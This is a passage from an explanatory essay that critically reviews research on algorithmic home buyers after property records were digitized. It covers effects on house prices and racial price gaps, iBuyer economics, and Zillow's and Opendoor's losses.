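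This criticism doesn't undermine Raymond's result, because the jump is visible in the raw data. The false patterns in Roth's simulation also came from a trend that existed before the treatment, whereas algorithmic investors' share was close to zero before digitization. The simplest version of Raymond's analysis does detect some differences between counties in those earlier years (p = 0.007), but they are at most 0.3 percentage points, much too small to explain a rise of 2 points.

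### Was it the records that attracted them?

A new factory might attract investors to a county and also give the county the money to digitize its records. Algorithmic purchases would then rise after digitization even if the digital records did not cause the increase.

Raymond could test this because counties scanned their records in batches, so for a while only some houses were in the database. The dates for individual houses came from ATTOM, a property-data company. After a county began digitizing, the chance that an algorithmic investor bought a house already in the database rose by 1.2 percentage points. It did not rise for houses in the same block group, a census area of about 700 homes, whose records were still on paper. Even within a single census block, which has about 30 homes, the rise was 1 percentage point for digitized houses and close to zero for the rest. A new factory should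 have made both kinds of house more attractive, so it is unlikely to explain the difference.

This is strong evidence that the firms needed the records, but it doesn't completely rule out that a factory attracted them. A firm that could value only digitized houses would buy only those, even if it came because of a factory. This explanation is unlikely, though, because the counties finished their databases on different dates, and a new employer would have had to arrive in each county just as it finished.

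Counties also didn't scan records in random order. They generally started with the most recent sales, and a house that sold last year may differ from one that a family has owned for 40 years. Raymond found only small differences between houses digitized early and late. Age was the strongest predictor, and a house one standard deviation older was 3 percentage points more likely to be digitized early.

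The same data provide the better check on the labels. Among houses sold in the same block group and year, digitized ones were 1.5 percentage points more likely to go to an algorithmic investor and 0.4 points less likely to go to a human investor, though the second difference could easily be chance. If the labels were meaningless, the two groups should have responded to digitization in the same way.

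The completeness of the records mattered as well as their availability. Some assessors had recorded the number of bedrooms, bathrooms and storeys for nearly every house, while others had left many blanks. Algorithmic investors were 1.3 percentage points more likely to enter a county after digitization for each extra percentage point of completeness beforehand. A county one standard deviation above average in completeness was 22 percentage points more likely to attract them. Careful record-keeping may go with other things that attract investors, such as a competent local government, but Raymond argues that it mostly reflects old local habits.

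In Wilson County, Tennessee, a record-keeping rule may have kept algorithmic investors away. Raymond found that the county counted a room as a bedroom only if it had a particular type of closet, so its records listed most houses as having no bedrooms. Algorithmic investors bought few houses there, although the county is close to Nashville and resembles places where they bought many. Human investors, who could see the bedrooms, bought heavily. One county is limited evidence, but the closet rule is unlikely to reflect local economic growth, which could also affect where investors buy.

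### Could digitization have changed the market by itself?

Online records might help everybody, including a local investor who wants to know what the house next door sold for. If so, better information rather than algorithmic competition would have caused some of the later changes in the market.

Raymond looked for an effect of digitization alone in the counties that algorithmic investors never entered. Human investors there bought an average of 25 houses a year, and digitization changed this by an estimated two houses, which was not a detectable change. Total sales and the time houses took to sell didn't change detectably either. The only sign that digitization alone may have had an effect is that human investors' share of sales fell by 0.6 percentage points, from a base of about 7.5%.

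The evidence is fairly weak, because the estimate for human purchases is compatible with anything from a fall of 10 houses to a rise of 14. The markets were also small, with about 330 sales a year, compared with roughly 1,300 in the average county in the study. Digitization might have a larger effect in a city, where an investor can't keep track of every sale by word of mouth.

Another worry is that firms could train a model in a digitized county and use it in one that still had paper records. Raymond tested this by training a separate model on past sales in each of the 400 counties, then trying it in its own county and in another chosen at random, with 100 repetitions. The average error was about $20,000, or 10% of the sale price, in the model's own county and nearly $80,000, or 39%, in the other. The gap was narrower when measured by the mean squared error in the logarithm of price, which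 gives large misses more weight. That error was 0.66 in the model's own county and 1.39 in the other.

A real firm would probably do better than this simulation, because it could combine data from many counties and apply the model to a neighbouring county. But if firms had managed to buy in undigitized counties, the comparison group would have looked more like the digitized counties, and Raymond would have underestimated the effect of digitization.

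### What the firms brought besides models

The firms that responded to digitization were also large and well funded, so the study measures what happens when companies like Amherst arrive. It can't show what would happen if a contractor with one rental property got the same software because, as far as Raymond could tell, hardly any small investors in the data used models.

The four states also had some of the best property records in the country. Texas, Alaska and Utah don't record sale prices publicly, so putting their records online would provide less data for training a model. Firms there would have to get prices elsewhere, and the public records might make much less difference to where they buy.

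In the early 2010s a firm needed a team of specialists to build a valuation model, so Raymond could identify the firms that had one from staff lists. She notes that large language models and new sources of data have since made predictive tools much more widely available. Small investors can now use these tools without hiring a data scientist, so staff lists would miss many of them, and paper records may no longer be much of a barrier to entry.

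## What happens to the prices that other buyers pay?

Raymond estimates that putting a county's property records online raised house prices by about 3% within three years, although algorithmic investors bought only about 2% of the houses. That is about $6,000 on a house at the average price of $207,000. Prices rose about 5% for homes sold by Black and Hispanic owners as a group, and about 2% for homes sold by White owners. Households and human investors bought nearly all of these homes, so they paid most of the increase.

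### When prices rose

Raymond compared prices in the same neighbourhoods before and after digitization. She adjusted for features such as floor area and age, so that more sales of bigger houses wouldn't look like a rise in prices. Prices were stable before digitization and started to rise in the year after it. By the third year they were about 3% higher, and they stayed there through the fifth.

In the paper's introduction, Raymond also mentions a slight dip in prices in the first year and suggests that the earliest algorithmic buyers took advantage of having few rivals. She doesn't mention the dip when she reports the results. The two accounts are compatible if prices dipped in the year of digitization and rose from the next year on, but the dip is too small to support much of a conclusion. A lack of rivals also explains a late rise better than a fall, because a lone algorithmic firm in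 the three-house example left prices unchanged. A fall would need another cause, such as sellers accepting less for a quick sale.

Algorithmic investors' share of sales peaked one year after digitization, but prices took about three years to reach their new level. This delay fits the theory. Prices may depend on how many firms compete rather than on how many houses they buy, or higher prices may spread slowly from one sale to the next. The number of competing firms in each county is unknown, so we can't tell from the timing which explanation is right.

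The 3% figure is less certain than the market-share estimates. Raymond had to use ordinary regression because there were so many neighbourhoods, and that method tends to understate effects that grow over time. She also calculated the margin of error as if neighbourhoods in the same county were independent. The real uncertainty is probably larger, because each whole county went digital on a single date and a new employer could raise prices in all its neighbourhoods at once.

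She also ran a county-level analysis that adjusted for which counties the firms chose. She estimated that prices rose 2% where algorithmic investors entered, with a standard error of about the same size, so the true effect could be anything from a 2% fall to a 6% rise. Prices didn't change detectably in counties that these investors never entered. An average rise is plausible, but the evidence for it is not strong.

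### Measuring the race penalty

Relative prices are a sharper test of the theory. Raymond needed a group of houses that people might undervalue, so she chose homes with minority owners. Earlier research had found, for example, that appraisers seem to pick different comparable sales depending on what race they think the owner is.

The race penalty is the gap between the sale prices of similar homes in one neighbourhood sold by minority and by White owners. Raymond estimates it with this equation:

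ln p(i, b, t) = β · M(i, t) + γ · X(i, t) + λ(b, t) + ε(i, b, t)

The left side is the logarithm of the price of house i, in block group b and year t. M(i, t) equals 1 if the seller is Black or Hispanic and 0 if the seller is White. X(i, t) stands for recorded features such as floor area, bedrooms, age and lot size, and γ for their effects. λ(b, t) is a separate price level for every block group in every year, so the equation compares only houses that sold in the same block group and year. β is the difference in log price associated with the seller's race, and ε covers everything else.

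Deeds don't record race, so Raymond used software that predicts it from first and last names. In tests, the software correctly classified 92% of White, 86% of Hispanic and 74% of Black names. Misclassifying some sellers probably makes the penalty look smaller than it is. Another method, which combines surnames with the neighbourhood's racial make-up, gives a larger penalty.

Before digitization, the penalty was 5.8 log points (a log point is close to 1% when changes are small). A minority owner therefore received about $12,000 less for a house of average price. Afterwards the penalty was 3.2 log points, or 45% smaller.

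The penalty is smaller when houses are matched more closely by location. In Raymond's 2024 draft, it was 14% among houses in the same county. In the newer version, it is 7.1 log points within a census tract (about 2,000 homes), 5.8 within a block group (about 700) and 2.9 within a single block (about 30). Some of the 5.8 points therefore probably reflects differences in location, such as being near a busy road. These differences have less effect on the estimated change over time, because they stay the same when the records go online. The penalty fell by about 40% within tracts and within blocks too, although the estimate for blocks is only just distinguishable from zero.

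### Who stopped paying less?

The race penalty is a discount for buyers, so when it shrinks, they pay more for minority-owned homes. Digitization reduced the discount for every type of buyer that had one. The table gives the penalty in log points.

| Buyer | Before digitization | After digitization, all counties | After, where algorithmic investors were active | After, where they were absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
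| All buyers | 5.8 | 3.2 | 2.4 | 5.2 |
| Owner-occupiers | 5.5 | 3.3 | 2.6 | 5.0 |
| Human investors | 8.9 | 1.9 | 1.1 | 4.3 |
| Algorithmic investors | Hardly any purchases | None detected | None detected | No purchases |

Buyers did not pay less for houses. The price penalty for minority sellers shrank because their sale prices rose faster than those of White sellers.

The results are much more precise for owner-occupiers than for human investors. Owner-occupiers' discount ended up 2.4 log points smaller in counties where algorithmic investors were active than in counties where they weren't, with a standard error of 0.4. For human investors, the difference was 3.2 points with a standard error of 2.5, so it could be due to chance. Human investors' discount may have halved even in counties without algorithmic investors. Their starting discount is also uncertain, because Raymond's appendix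 gives it as 9.8 rather than 8.9.

The difference between the last two columns is the main evidence that algorithmic investors, rather than the online records themselves, reduced the penalty. But Raymond compares both columns with the same starting figure, which covers all counties. If the penalty was already smaller in the places that algorithmic investors later chose, some of the difference existed before they arrived.

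The penalty may also have been shrinking for other reasons, such as a decline in distressed sales as the housing crisis faded. The equation lets each neighbourhood's price level change from year to year but has no separate term for a general trend in the penalty. Such a trend should also have appeared in counties without algorithmic investors, but the penalty barely changed there. This makes a general trend a less likely explanation, though those counties had much smaller housing markets and may have recovered from the crisis differently.

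The 2024 draft reported a stronger result, that the penalty disappeared within six years of digitization. Only counties that digitized early have six years of data afterwards, so that result may not hold for the rest. The newer version reports an average over all the years after digitization, which is a safer summary.

### How 2% of purchases can move the market

Algorithmic investors' own purchases can't explain these changes. To raise the average price by 3% on their own, they would have had to pay more than twice what everyone else paid. They bought more heavily from minority owners, making about 4% of all purchases from these owners in the counties where they were active. If their purchases had carried no penalty for minority owners while the penalty in everyone else's purchases stayed the same, the average penalty would have fallen by only 0.2 log points. In those counties it was 3.4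 points below the starting figure.

Raymond divides the fall in the penalty into a part due to changes in what each type of buyer paid and a part due to changes in who was buying. For each existing type of buyer, the formula is

contribution = share after × (penalty after − penalty before) + penalty before × (share after − share before)

The first term is the change within each buyer type, and the second is the effect of the change in its share of purchases. Algorithmic investors are counted separately because there was no penalty to measure for them before digitization. By this calculation, 98% of the fall came from changes within buyer types.

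Owner-occupiers account for most of the fall in the discount because they made about 88% of all purchases after digitization. Their discount fell by 2.2 points, which contributes 1.9 points to the total. Human investors' discount fell by 7 points, but they made only about 9% of purchases, so they contribute 0.7 points. The owner-occupiers' share is about three-quarters based on these rounded figures, and about 80% in Raymond's own calculation.

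This accounting doesn't prove that any household raised its bid. Part of the fall in owner-occupiers' average discount, from 5.5 to 2.6 points, probably came from algorithmic investors buying the most underpriced minority-owned homes, which left households with homes that had a smaller discount all along. But this can't explain much of the fall. Losing 4% of these homes would have that effect only if the lost homes had been selling for less than half the price of similar White-owned ones.

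So other buyers must have paid more, and scarcity is one possible reason. Suppose a town has 100 houses for sale, and 100 households would each pay at least $200,000 for one. If algorithmic firms buy two of the houses, the price has to rise until two households drop out. If one household drops out for each $3,000 increase, all the houses sell for $6,000 (3%) more. The effect is smaller if more owners decide to sell when prices rise, but the number of houses for sale can't grow much in the short run.

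Algorithmic firms also bid on many more houses than they buy. If sellers accept one offer in ten, as they did from Amherst in 2019, firms that make 4% of the purchases from minority owners may have bid on as many as 40% of those homes. If every bid eliminated the penalty, the average penalty would fall by 2.3 log points, about two-thirds of the fall in counties with algorithmic investors. That assumption is generous, and the share of homes that received bids would be below 40% if several firms bid on the same house. Some of the fall therefore probably came from houses that no algorithmic firm bid on, either because buyers expected a bid or because prices nearby had risen.

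### Rival bids or comparable sales?

Raymond compared digitized homes with homes whose records were still on paper to find out whether rival bids or comparable sales did more to reduce the race penalty. Algorithmic investors rarely bought homes with paper records, so those homes presumably attracted few of their bids. But an appraiser can use a recent sale next door to value either kind of home just as easily, so comparable sales should have reduced the penalty for both.

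Raymond tested this on about 2.4 million purchases by owner-occupiers and human investors, again comparing homes that sold in the same block group and year. For homes with digitized records, the penalty fell by about 3 log points, from 7, after the county went digital. For homes with records still on paper, it grew by an estimated 0.4 points, which is indistinguishable from no change.

This favours rival bids as the explanation, at least for owner-occupiers, who made most of the purchases and show the same pattern when analysed separately. Human investors may have responded more to comparable sales, because their estimated discount fell by 5.6 points even for homes with paper records. But the standard error is also 5.6 points, so this is very weak evidence.

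The test doesn't rule out comparable sales for owner-occupiers either. Across all the purchases, the margin of error for homes on paper is wide enough to include a fall of almost 2 points.

A bigger limitation is that Raymond couldn't observe bids. She knows where algorithmic investors bought and infers that they bid on similar homes nearby. She therefore can't tell how many bids a home received, whether an algorithmic firm was the runner-up, or whether a household raised its offer only because it feared an algorithmic firm would bid.

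Online records may also give comparable sales more influence on prices. Fu, Jin and Liu (2023) studied the Zestimate, an estimate of a home's value that Zillow publishes on its website. When Zillow changed its formula, the estimates moved without any change in the houses, and listing and selling outcomes responded significantly. After a home was listed or sold, Zillow's software quickly updated its estimates for that home and comparable ones. A high price for one house could therefore raise the prices of others, although in simulations the disturbances faded.

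A website needs digital records to estimate a house's value well. A high sale price might therefore raise the published estimate for a nearby house with digitized records, but not for its neighbour with paper records. In Raymond's test, the difference would count as an effect of rival bids, even if no algorithmic firm had bid on either house.

The test also measures only the race penalty. It compares homes within the same neighbourhood and year, so it leaves out any price rise they all shared. It can't show whether rival bids, comparable sales or scarcity caused the average rise of 3%.

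### Better predictions or more money?

In the town with 100 houses, prices would rise just as much if a rich buyer picked two of them at random. The large landlords that use models were also rich buyers. *The Impact of Institutional Owners on Housing Markets* (Gorback, Qian and Zhu, 2025) describes how Invitation Homes began in 2013 to sell public debt securities backed by the rent from its houses, which cost less than traditional debt. By 2024 the industry had raised nearly $80 billion this way, including $7.2 billion for Amherst. Local investors and households had no comparable way to borrow.

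Gorback and colleagues tracked 58 companies that rent out single-family houses across the United States from 2010 to 2022. They estimate that a one-standard-deviation increase in these companies' share of a neighbourhood's houses raised prices by 1.58 percentage points. This estimate isn't directly comparable with Raymond's 3%, which measures the effect of a county going digital rather than of companies owning more of a neighbourhood's houses.

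Companies choose where to buy, so Gorback and colleagues needed a source of growth in company purchases that didn't depend on local prices. They measured how well a neighbourhood's housing in 1990 suited large landlords rather than small ones. They combined this with the amount of venture capital going into software for managing rented homes remotely, which they used as a sign that scattered houses were becoming cheaper to run. One such platform costs about $60 a month for a landlord with one property, but less than $3 a month per home for a landlord with 100.

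None of this involves predicting what a house is worth, so the result suggests that more buyers with money can raise prices even if their valuations are no better than before. But it doesn't isolate the effect of money, because some of the biggest companies in the industry, including Amherst and Invitation Homes, also use valuation models.

The effect varied over time. Gorback and colleagues found roughly constant prices from 2010 to 2014, falling prices from 2015 to 2019, and rising prices during the pandemic, when demand for space increased. They suggest that landlords' purchases propped up prices after the crash, and that later growth in the number of renters may have made some neighbourhoods less attractive to buyers. Raymond's data cover almost the same years, so her 3% may average over periods with different effects. Gorback and colleagues note, however, that four other recent studies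 of large landlords all found that prices rose.

iBuyers offer a different comparison because they put their houses back on the market within months. Chen, Nie and colleagues (2023), in *Dance with Algorithms*, used Zillow's national sales data and the staggered arrival of iBuyers in different places, and found that iBuyers raised local home prices by 4.1%. A permanent loss of houses to landlords can't be the cause here. But iBuyers chose where to launch, which counties' scanning schedules did not depend on in Raymond's study, so rising prices may have attracted them. They also repair houses before reselling them, which could raise recorded prices without making an unchanged house any dearer.

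Chen and colleagues found a sign that iBuyers affected home sales through information as well as cash. The number of sales rose after iBuyers arrived in most places, but it fell in states where sale prices are not public. A valuation model is harder to train without those prices, but cash works equally well. This is weak evidence because the states also differ in other ways.

A change in relative prices is better evidence that prediction is affecting prices than a rise in the average price. A buyer whose only advantage is having more to spend has no obvious reason to raise the price of one house more than that of a similar house in the same street. But a buyer whose model ignores the seller's race has reason to bid up minority-owned houses in particular, because they look like bargains.

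In *Attenuating Racial Price Differentials in the Housing Market*, Cheng, Forman and Liu studied whether the prices buyers paid to iBuyers and other sellers differed by the buyer's race. They used about 1.5 million sales from 2004 to 2020 in Phoenix, Atlanta and four Texas cities, and compared different sales of the same house. Black buyers paid 1% to 4% more than White buyers for comparable homes, but this premium largely disappeared when they bought from an iBuyer.

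The premium also shrank across the whole market after iBuyers arrived in Phoenix, Atlanta and Texas. Once Cheng and colleagues accounted for this wider decline, buying from an iBuyer made a detectable further difference only in Phoenix. As with the race penalty, most of the change seems to have affected people who never dealt with an algorithmic firm. But each market has only one date of entry, so anything else that reduced the premium in the same years could be mistaken for an effect of the iBuyers. Using the dates when iBuyers entered each neighbourhood gave similar results, which slightly reduces this concern.

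Cheng and colleagues then looked at flippers, people who buy houses, renovate them and soon resell them. Flippers have money and a business similar to that of the algorithmic firms, but they rely on their own knowledge of the market. Black buyers paid flippers a substantial extra premium in Atlanta and Texas but none in Phoenix. Having money and reselling quickly are evidently not enough to remove the premium.

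The extra premium may have disappeared for reasons other than accurate prediction. iBuyers let people tour empty houses alone and simplify the negotiation, so a seller's prejudice has fewer chances to affect the price. The extra premium was also smaller among flippers who resold more houses, so professional habits may matter more than software.

More money from additional bidders could also reduce the race penalty in Raymond's study, even without any prediction, if minority sellers attract fewer bidders. Suppose each bidder's maximum price is equally likely to be anywhere from $180,000 to $220,000, and a house sells for the second-highest maximum. A house with two bidders sells for $193,300 on average, and an identical house with six bidders sells for $208,600. If each house gets one more bidder of the same kind, the average prices rise to $200,000 and $210,000. The gap shrinks from about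 $15,000 to $10,000, even though the new bidders have no better information than the others.

The homes whose records were still on paper make this explanation less convincing. They were for sale in the same neighbourhoods in the same years, so a buyer with plenty of cash and no model could have bid on them too. Yet Raymond detected a fall in the price penalty on minority-owned homes only among those with digitized records, so the extra money seems to have gone to those homes. It is harder to establish whether the data led firms to the right price, because a firm that overestimated the value of minority-owned homes would also have narrowed the gap.

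## Do algorithmic buyers correct human mistakes, or do they overpay?

The race penalty shrank after counties put their records online. One possible explanation is that people had undervalued minority-owned homes, and algorithmic investors' bids for these bargains brought prices closer to what the homes were worth. The other is that the homes had defects that visitors noticed but the records left out, such as a worn kitchen or a leaking roof. In that case the old discount was fair, and the firms overpaid.

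The price gap narrows under either explanation, but the firms' later results should differ. A firm that bought a bargain can resell it for its full value, but if the firm missed a leak, the next buyer will probably notice it. Both can happen at once. In the three-house example, competing firms paid too little for a house that people undervalued and too much for a damp one. A test of averages can therefore only show which mistake was larger overall.

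### Looking for defects in photographs

Raymond collected pictures of homes for sale on Zillow in the summer of 2023 and matched them to about 35,000 past sales. An image-recognition model converted each picture into an embedding, a list of numbers that summarises how the house looks. She then re-estimated the race penalty, adjusting for these numbers as well as the recorded features. If minority-owned homes had sold for less because they looked shabbier, the adjustment should have shrunk the penalty.

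Accounting for how homes looked barely reduced the penalty. Among about 17,000 sales from before digitization, it was 5.9 log points with the recorded features alone, 5.1 after adding exteriors, and 5.2 after adding interiors too. The last estimate has a standard error of 1.8, so the true penalty among homes that look alike could be anywhere from about 2 to 9 log points.

The pictures are also much newer than many of the sales. A house that sold with a worn kitchen in 2012 may have had a new one by the time it was listed in 2023. Sellers choose flattering pictures, and no picture shows noise or damp under the floor.

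The pictures also explained little about prices in general. Recorded features and location accounted for 87.4% of the variation in log prices, and adding the pictures raised this to 88.7%. If the pictures captured only a seventh of the differences in condition that buyers had seen at the time, adjusting for them would shrink the penalty by about a seventh even if condition explained all of it. Raymond found a reduction of about that size. The test makes it less likely that visible shabbiness explains the penalty, but it is weak evidence about hidden defects.

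### What the firms earned

The firms' profits are better evidence, because a defect can lower the resale price even if no photograph shows it. Raymond found that algorithmic investors paid about the same for similar homes regardless of the seller's race. If minority-owned homes were worth 5.8% less, and the next buyers could see why, the firms should have earned about 6 log points less when they resold them.

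Raymond calculated two margins. The resale margin is the logarithm of the resale price minus the logarithm of the purchase price. The assessment margin replaces the resale price with the county tax assessor's next valuation. She compared homes that the firms bought in the same neighbourhood and year, and inferred the seller's race by two methods. The table shows how much larger each margin was on homes from minority sellers than on homes from White sellers, in log points. An asterisk marks statistical significance at the 5% level.

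| Margin | Basis for inferring the seller's race | Compared within a census tract | Compared within a block group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resale | First and last name | 0.7 | 0.8* |
| Resale | Surname and neighbourhood | 1.1* | 0.8 |
| Assessment | First and last name | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Assessment | Surname and neighbourhood | 0.8* | 0.6* |

Raymond writes that there is no statistically significant difference, but all eight of her estimates are positive and four are significant. The estimates overlap too much to count as eight separate tests, but none is evidence that the firms did worse on minority-owned homes.

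The resale estimates are precise enough to detect overpayment on the scale of the old penalty. Such overpayment would have produced a shortfall of about 6 log points, and each estimate rules out a shortfall of more than about 0.2. The small advantage is also consistent with people having undervalued the homes, because firms that compete for bargains bid away most of the profit.

The main weakness of the resale test is that it covers fewer than 28,000 of the roughly 122,000 homes the firms bought, because many of the firms are landlords that keep their houses. If the firms resold the homes that turned out well and kept the disappointing ones, the measured margins would be too high. This would bias the comparison only if the firms did it more with minority-owned homes, which they might have done if those homes had more hidden defects.

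The assessment test has better coverage, because it includes up to 93,000 purchases and doesn't depend on which homes the firms resold, but it is much less able to detect overpayment. An assessor who works from the same recorded features as the firms' models will miss the same defects. An assessor who takes the recent sale price into account will also tend to value the home near what the firm paid.

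Both margins also exclude repair costs. Algorithmic investors paid an average of $229,000 for a house, so a 5.8% discount would have been about $13,000. If homes from minority sellers needed that much more in repairs, the firms could have resold them at normal prices and still have overpaid by not getting the discount.

Raymond checked for this in the assessors' records of "improvements" and found almost no difference by the seller's race. Within block groups, improvements were valued $150 lower for homes from minority sellers, with a standard error of about $500. But they averaged about $174,000 per home, which can't be renovation spending on houses that cost $229,000. Assessors commonly use "improvements" to mean the buildings on a plot, so Raymond seems to have compared the assessed values of buildings. New plumbing might not change those values at all, so we still don't know how much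 the repairs cost.

These records also weakly suggest that part of the race penalty was justified. Assessors valued the buildings that owner-occupiers bought from minority sellers at about $4,200 less than those of similar homes in the same block group. Raymond interprets this gap as lower spending on improvements. If the figures are instead building values, the homes may have been in slightly worse condition, or the assessors may have been following sale prices that were already too low. The homes that algorithmic investors bought from minority sellers show no such gap, so the firms may have bought the better ones.

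On balance, human error explains the resale margins better than overpayment does. That conclusion would change if repair bills differed between the two groups of houses by many thousands of dollars, and nobody has measured that difference directly. The comparison also can't show whether the firms overpaid for houses in general, because it only compares two groups of their purchases.

### When the buyer has to be quick

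iBuyers are a harder test of whether models value houses well, because they buy from owners who know the house better and soon have to resell it to somebody who has walked through it.

In the July 2022 version of their paper, since accepted by the *Journal of Political Economy*, Buchak and colleagues report that iBuyers paid 3.6% less than other buyers for homes with the same recorded features in the same zip code at the same time, or about $9,000 less for an average home. The iBuyers resold about half of their homes within three months and earned a gross spread of about 5% between purchase and resale prices. In a more recent article for Columbia Business School, Piskorski puts the average discount at 3%.

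Most of the spread therefore comes from buying at a discount, which owners accept because a listed home in these markets took about 90 days to sell. A positive spread doesn't show that iBuyers can spot houses that other people undervalue. Buchak and colleagues could match homes only on recorded features, so some of the discount may also reflect hidden defects. If so, the owners gave up less than $9,000 for a faster sale.

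iBuyers seem to know which houses their models value badly. Even in the areas where they were active, they bought nothing in the quarter of homes that were hardest to price from recorded features. Among the homes they did buy, they earned the lowest returns on the harder ones. They also avoided homes with less than a 20% chance of selling within three months, although the owners of those homes presumably had the most to gain from a quick sale.

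Recorded features and location explained over 80% of the price variation in iBuyers' transactions, compared with 68% in other transactions. Buchak and colleagues take this as confirmation that iBuyers price by algorithm. But buying more uniform houses would also produce this difference, so it is weaker evidence than which houses iBuyers avoided.

Buchak and colleagues explain these choices with a search model, which represents the time it takes buyers and sellers to find each other. In the model, each household owns one house and must sell it before buying another. Households sometimes need to move, perhaps for a new job. They can list the house and wait, or sell to an iBuyer immediately for less, and they differ in how much they dislike waiting. The iBuyer can own many houses, but it has only a rough idea of each one's quality and pays for upkeep while the house stands empty.

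Suppose two equally common types of house look identical in the data, but one is worth $205,000 and the other $195,000. Each owner will accept up to $12,000 less than the house is worth for a quick sale. The iBuyer spends $6,000 on holding and reselling a house. If it offers $194,000, both types of owner accept, and it breaks even because the houses are worth $200,000 on average.

Now suppose houses take longer to resell, so the cost rises to $8,000. The iBuyer has to cut its offer to $192,000, but the owner of the better house won't take less than $193,000. The iBuyer can now buy only the worse house, so it has to cut its offer again, to $187,000. A $2,000 increase in costs has reduced the offer by $7,000 and halved the number of houses the iBuyer buys. Slow markets therefore make adverse selection worse, which helps explain why iBuyers avoid houses that are hard to sell.

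Bigger valuation errors have a similar effect. If the houses were worth $210,000 and $190,000, the owner of the $210,000 house would refuse the original offer of $194,000. According to Piskorski, iBuyers' market share collapses in the model when the error is slightly above 5% of a home's value.

Buchak and colleagues changed the technology in their model to see what limits iBuyers. Before any changes, iBuyers handled roughly 5% of sales. Their share fell to just above 1% when they could no longer distinguish good houses from bad ones with the same recorded features. It fell almost to zero when they had perfect information but bought slowly, because impatient owners had no reason to use them. Even with perfect technology, they handled only 20% of sales. Their share nearly tripled when they could rent out their houses while waiting for a buyer, so empty houses are a major cost too.

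Nobody has seen a perfectly informed iBuyer, so these numbers depend on the model's assumptions. Buchak and colleagues fitted the model only to data from after real iBuyers had entered a market, yet it reproduced what happened when they entered. Prices rose and homes sold faster, even in sales without an iBuyer. This match is one reason to take the numbers seriously.

Prices may also rise after algorithmic firms enter because households will pay more for a house they know they can sell quickly later, even if nobody had undervalued it and nobody is overpaying now. This might explain part of a general rise in prices, but it wouldn't obviously raise prices more for minority-owned homes.

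In the latest version, Buchak and colleagues use the model to compare houses with cars. Cars are more alike and easier to price, and they can be moved to buyers, which may be why dealers have long been more common in the car market.

### Sharing the risk with the seller

An iBuyer that can't inspect a house thoroughly has to rely partly on what the owner reports about it. Zhang, Lu and Gui, in *iBuyer vs Agent*, analyse this as a signalling game, in which the iBuyer tries to infer what the owner knows from how the owner behaves. They find that an iBuyer with enough market power to resell its homes at good prices can earn more than it would by arranging traditional sales through agents. Without that power, adverse selection may prevent it from breaking even.

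Their solution is to make part of the payment depend on the resale price. Suppose two houses with the same records are worth $210,000 and $190,000, and their owners will give up at most $6,000 for a quick sale. A cash offer of $200,000 attracts only the owner of the worse house. If the iBuyer instead pays $100,000 immediately and half of the resale price later, the owners receive $205,000 and $195,000. Both accept, and the iBuyer breaks even before costs.

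Zhang and colleagues applied their results to major American housing markets and found that this arrangement could substantially raise iBuyers' profits. Offering owners a menu of contracts, a common remedy for hidden information, was less promising because it could be expensive. However, the delayed payment takes away some of what owners wanted from an iBuyer, because they have to wait for part of the money and don't know how much it will be. This could be a serious problem for a family that needs the cash for its next house.

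### Why Zillow lost money

An iBuyer has to estimate what a house is worth today and how much local prices will change before it resells. Errors about individual houses can cancel out. If a company buys equal numbers of houses that it overvalued by $20,000 and undervalued by $20,000, it breaks even. But an error about the local market affects every house the company buys there. If it expects prices to rise by 5% and they stay flat, it overpays by about $15,000 for each $300,000 house, and buying more houses increases the loss.

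Zillow closed its iBuying business, Zillow Offers, in November 2021. Its chief executive, Rich Barton, blamed the market, saying the "unpredictability in forecasting home prices far exceeds what we anticipated" (Kiger, 2021, *Flip Flop*). The company wrote down its houses by $569 million, or about $30,000 each. Piskorski puts the total losses at nearly $900 million.

Amit Seru, who worked on the search model with Buchak, gave Kiger two other explanations. Zillow entered late and bought unusual houses, which its model was worse at valuing. It also struggled to compete with traditional listings during the pandemic, so it began to pay more for standard houses than its model's estimates. The company chose to exceed those estimates, so this second mistake was not a model error.

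Random valuation errors can't explain an average loss of $30,000 across roughly 19,000 houses, because they would mostly have cancelled out. A bad forecast, deliberate overbidding and adverse selection could each explain it, and the average doesn't show how much each contributed. Results for individual houses would help, because a bad forecast should have caused similar losses on standard and unusual houses in the same city, while adverse selection should have caused larger losses on the unusual ones.

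The two kinds of error can also reinforce each other. If local prices rise faster than a company expects, owners turn down its offers and list their homes instead. If prices rise more slowly, the offers look generous and owners rush to accept, so the company buys the most houses when its forecast is too high. This adverse selection would occur even if every house in the city were identical.

Both men had reasons to favour their own explanations. Barton could present the failure as bad luck in a volatile market, and Seru had co-written a paper warning about the risks. Still, overbidding probably played a large part, because it also fits earlier reports that Zillow was rushing to catch up with its rivals.

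### Opendoor and Offerpad in 2026

Opendoor was still trying to make iBuying profitable in 2026. The company warned in its results announcement, *Q3 2025 Open House* (2025), that selling off old inventory would reduce its margins in the short term. Its new strategy was "higher volumes, faster turns, tighter spreads", according to AllMind AI's transcript, *Q3 2025 Opendoor Technologies Inc Earnings Call*. The company aimed to reach an adjusted net profit by the end of 2026, measured over the following 12 months.

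A tighter spread means paying owners closer to the resale price, which can attract better houses. In the example with the $205,000 and $195,000 houses, the owner of the better one would accept $194,000 but refuse $192,000. If Opendoor can resell faster and so reduce its holding costs, it could pay more and also suffer less from adverse selection. If its costs don't fall, the smaller spread leaves it less protection against mistakes.

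The early results were poor. Opendoor's revenue in the second quarter of 2026 was $883 million, 43.7% lower than a year earlier, according to StockStory's *Opendoor (NASDAQ:OPEN) Reports Sales Below Analyst Estimates In Q2 CY2026 Earnings* (2026). Its operating loss grew from 0.8% of revenue to 16.3%, or about $144 million. The company filed its third-quarter results on November 5, and its shares fell about 13% the next day, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Opendoor Technologies (OPEN) Drops 13% After Q3 2026 Earnings Filing* (2026).

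These losses don't show that Opendoor overpaid for houses. A company whose sales nearly halve still has to pay its engineers and office staff, so it can lose money even if it values every house correctly. The profit on each house, after repairs and holding costs, would be much better evidence of whether Opendoor overpaid.

Offerpad's difficulties in the same year came at least partly from market conditions that a better model of individual houses would not have changed. Johansen (2026), in *What Offerpad Solutions (OPAD) Said on Its Q3 Earnings Call*, reports that Offerpad's third-quarter revenue was $78.1 million, although the company had expected at least $90 million. Mortgage rates had risen quickly late in the quarter, which slowed sales, and Offerpad bought fewer houses in response.

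### A market where value is easier to measure

Resale prices are an imperfect measure of what a house is worth, because people set them. If all buyers undervalue houses with carports, a firm that buys one will resell it at the same low price, and its margin won't reveal the mistake. Baseball doesn't have this problem, because a player's contribution to winning doesn't depend on what anyone pays him.

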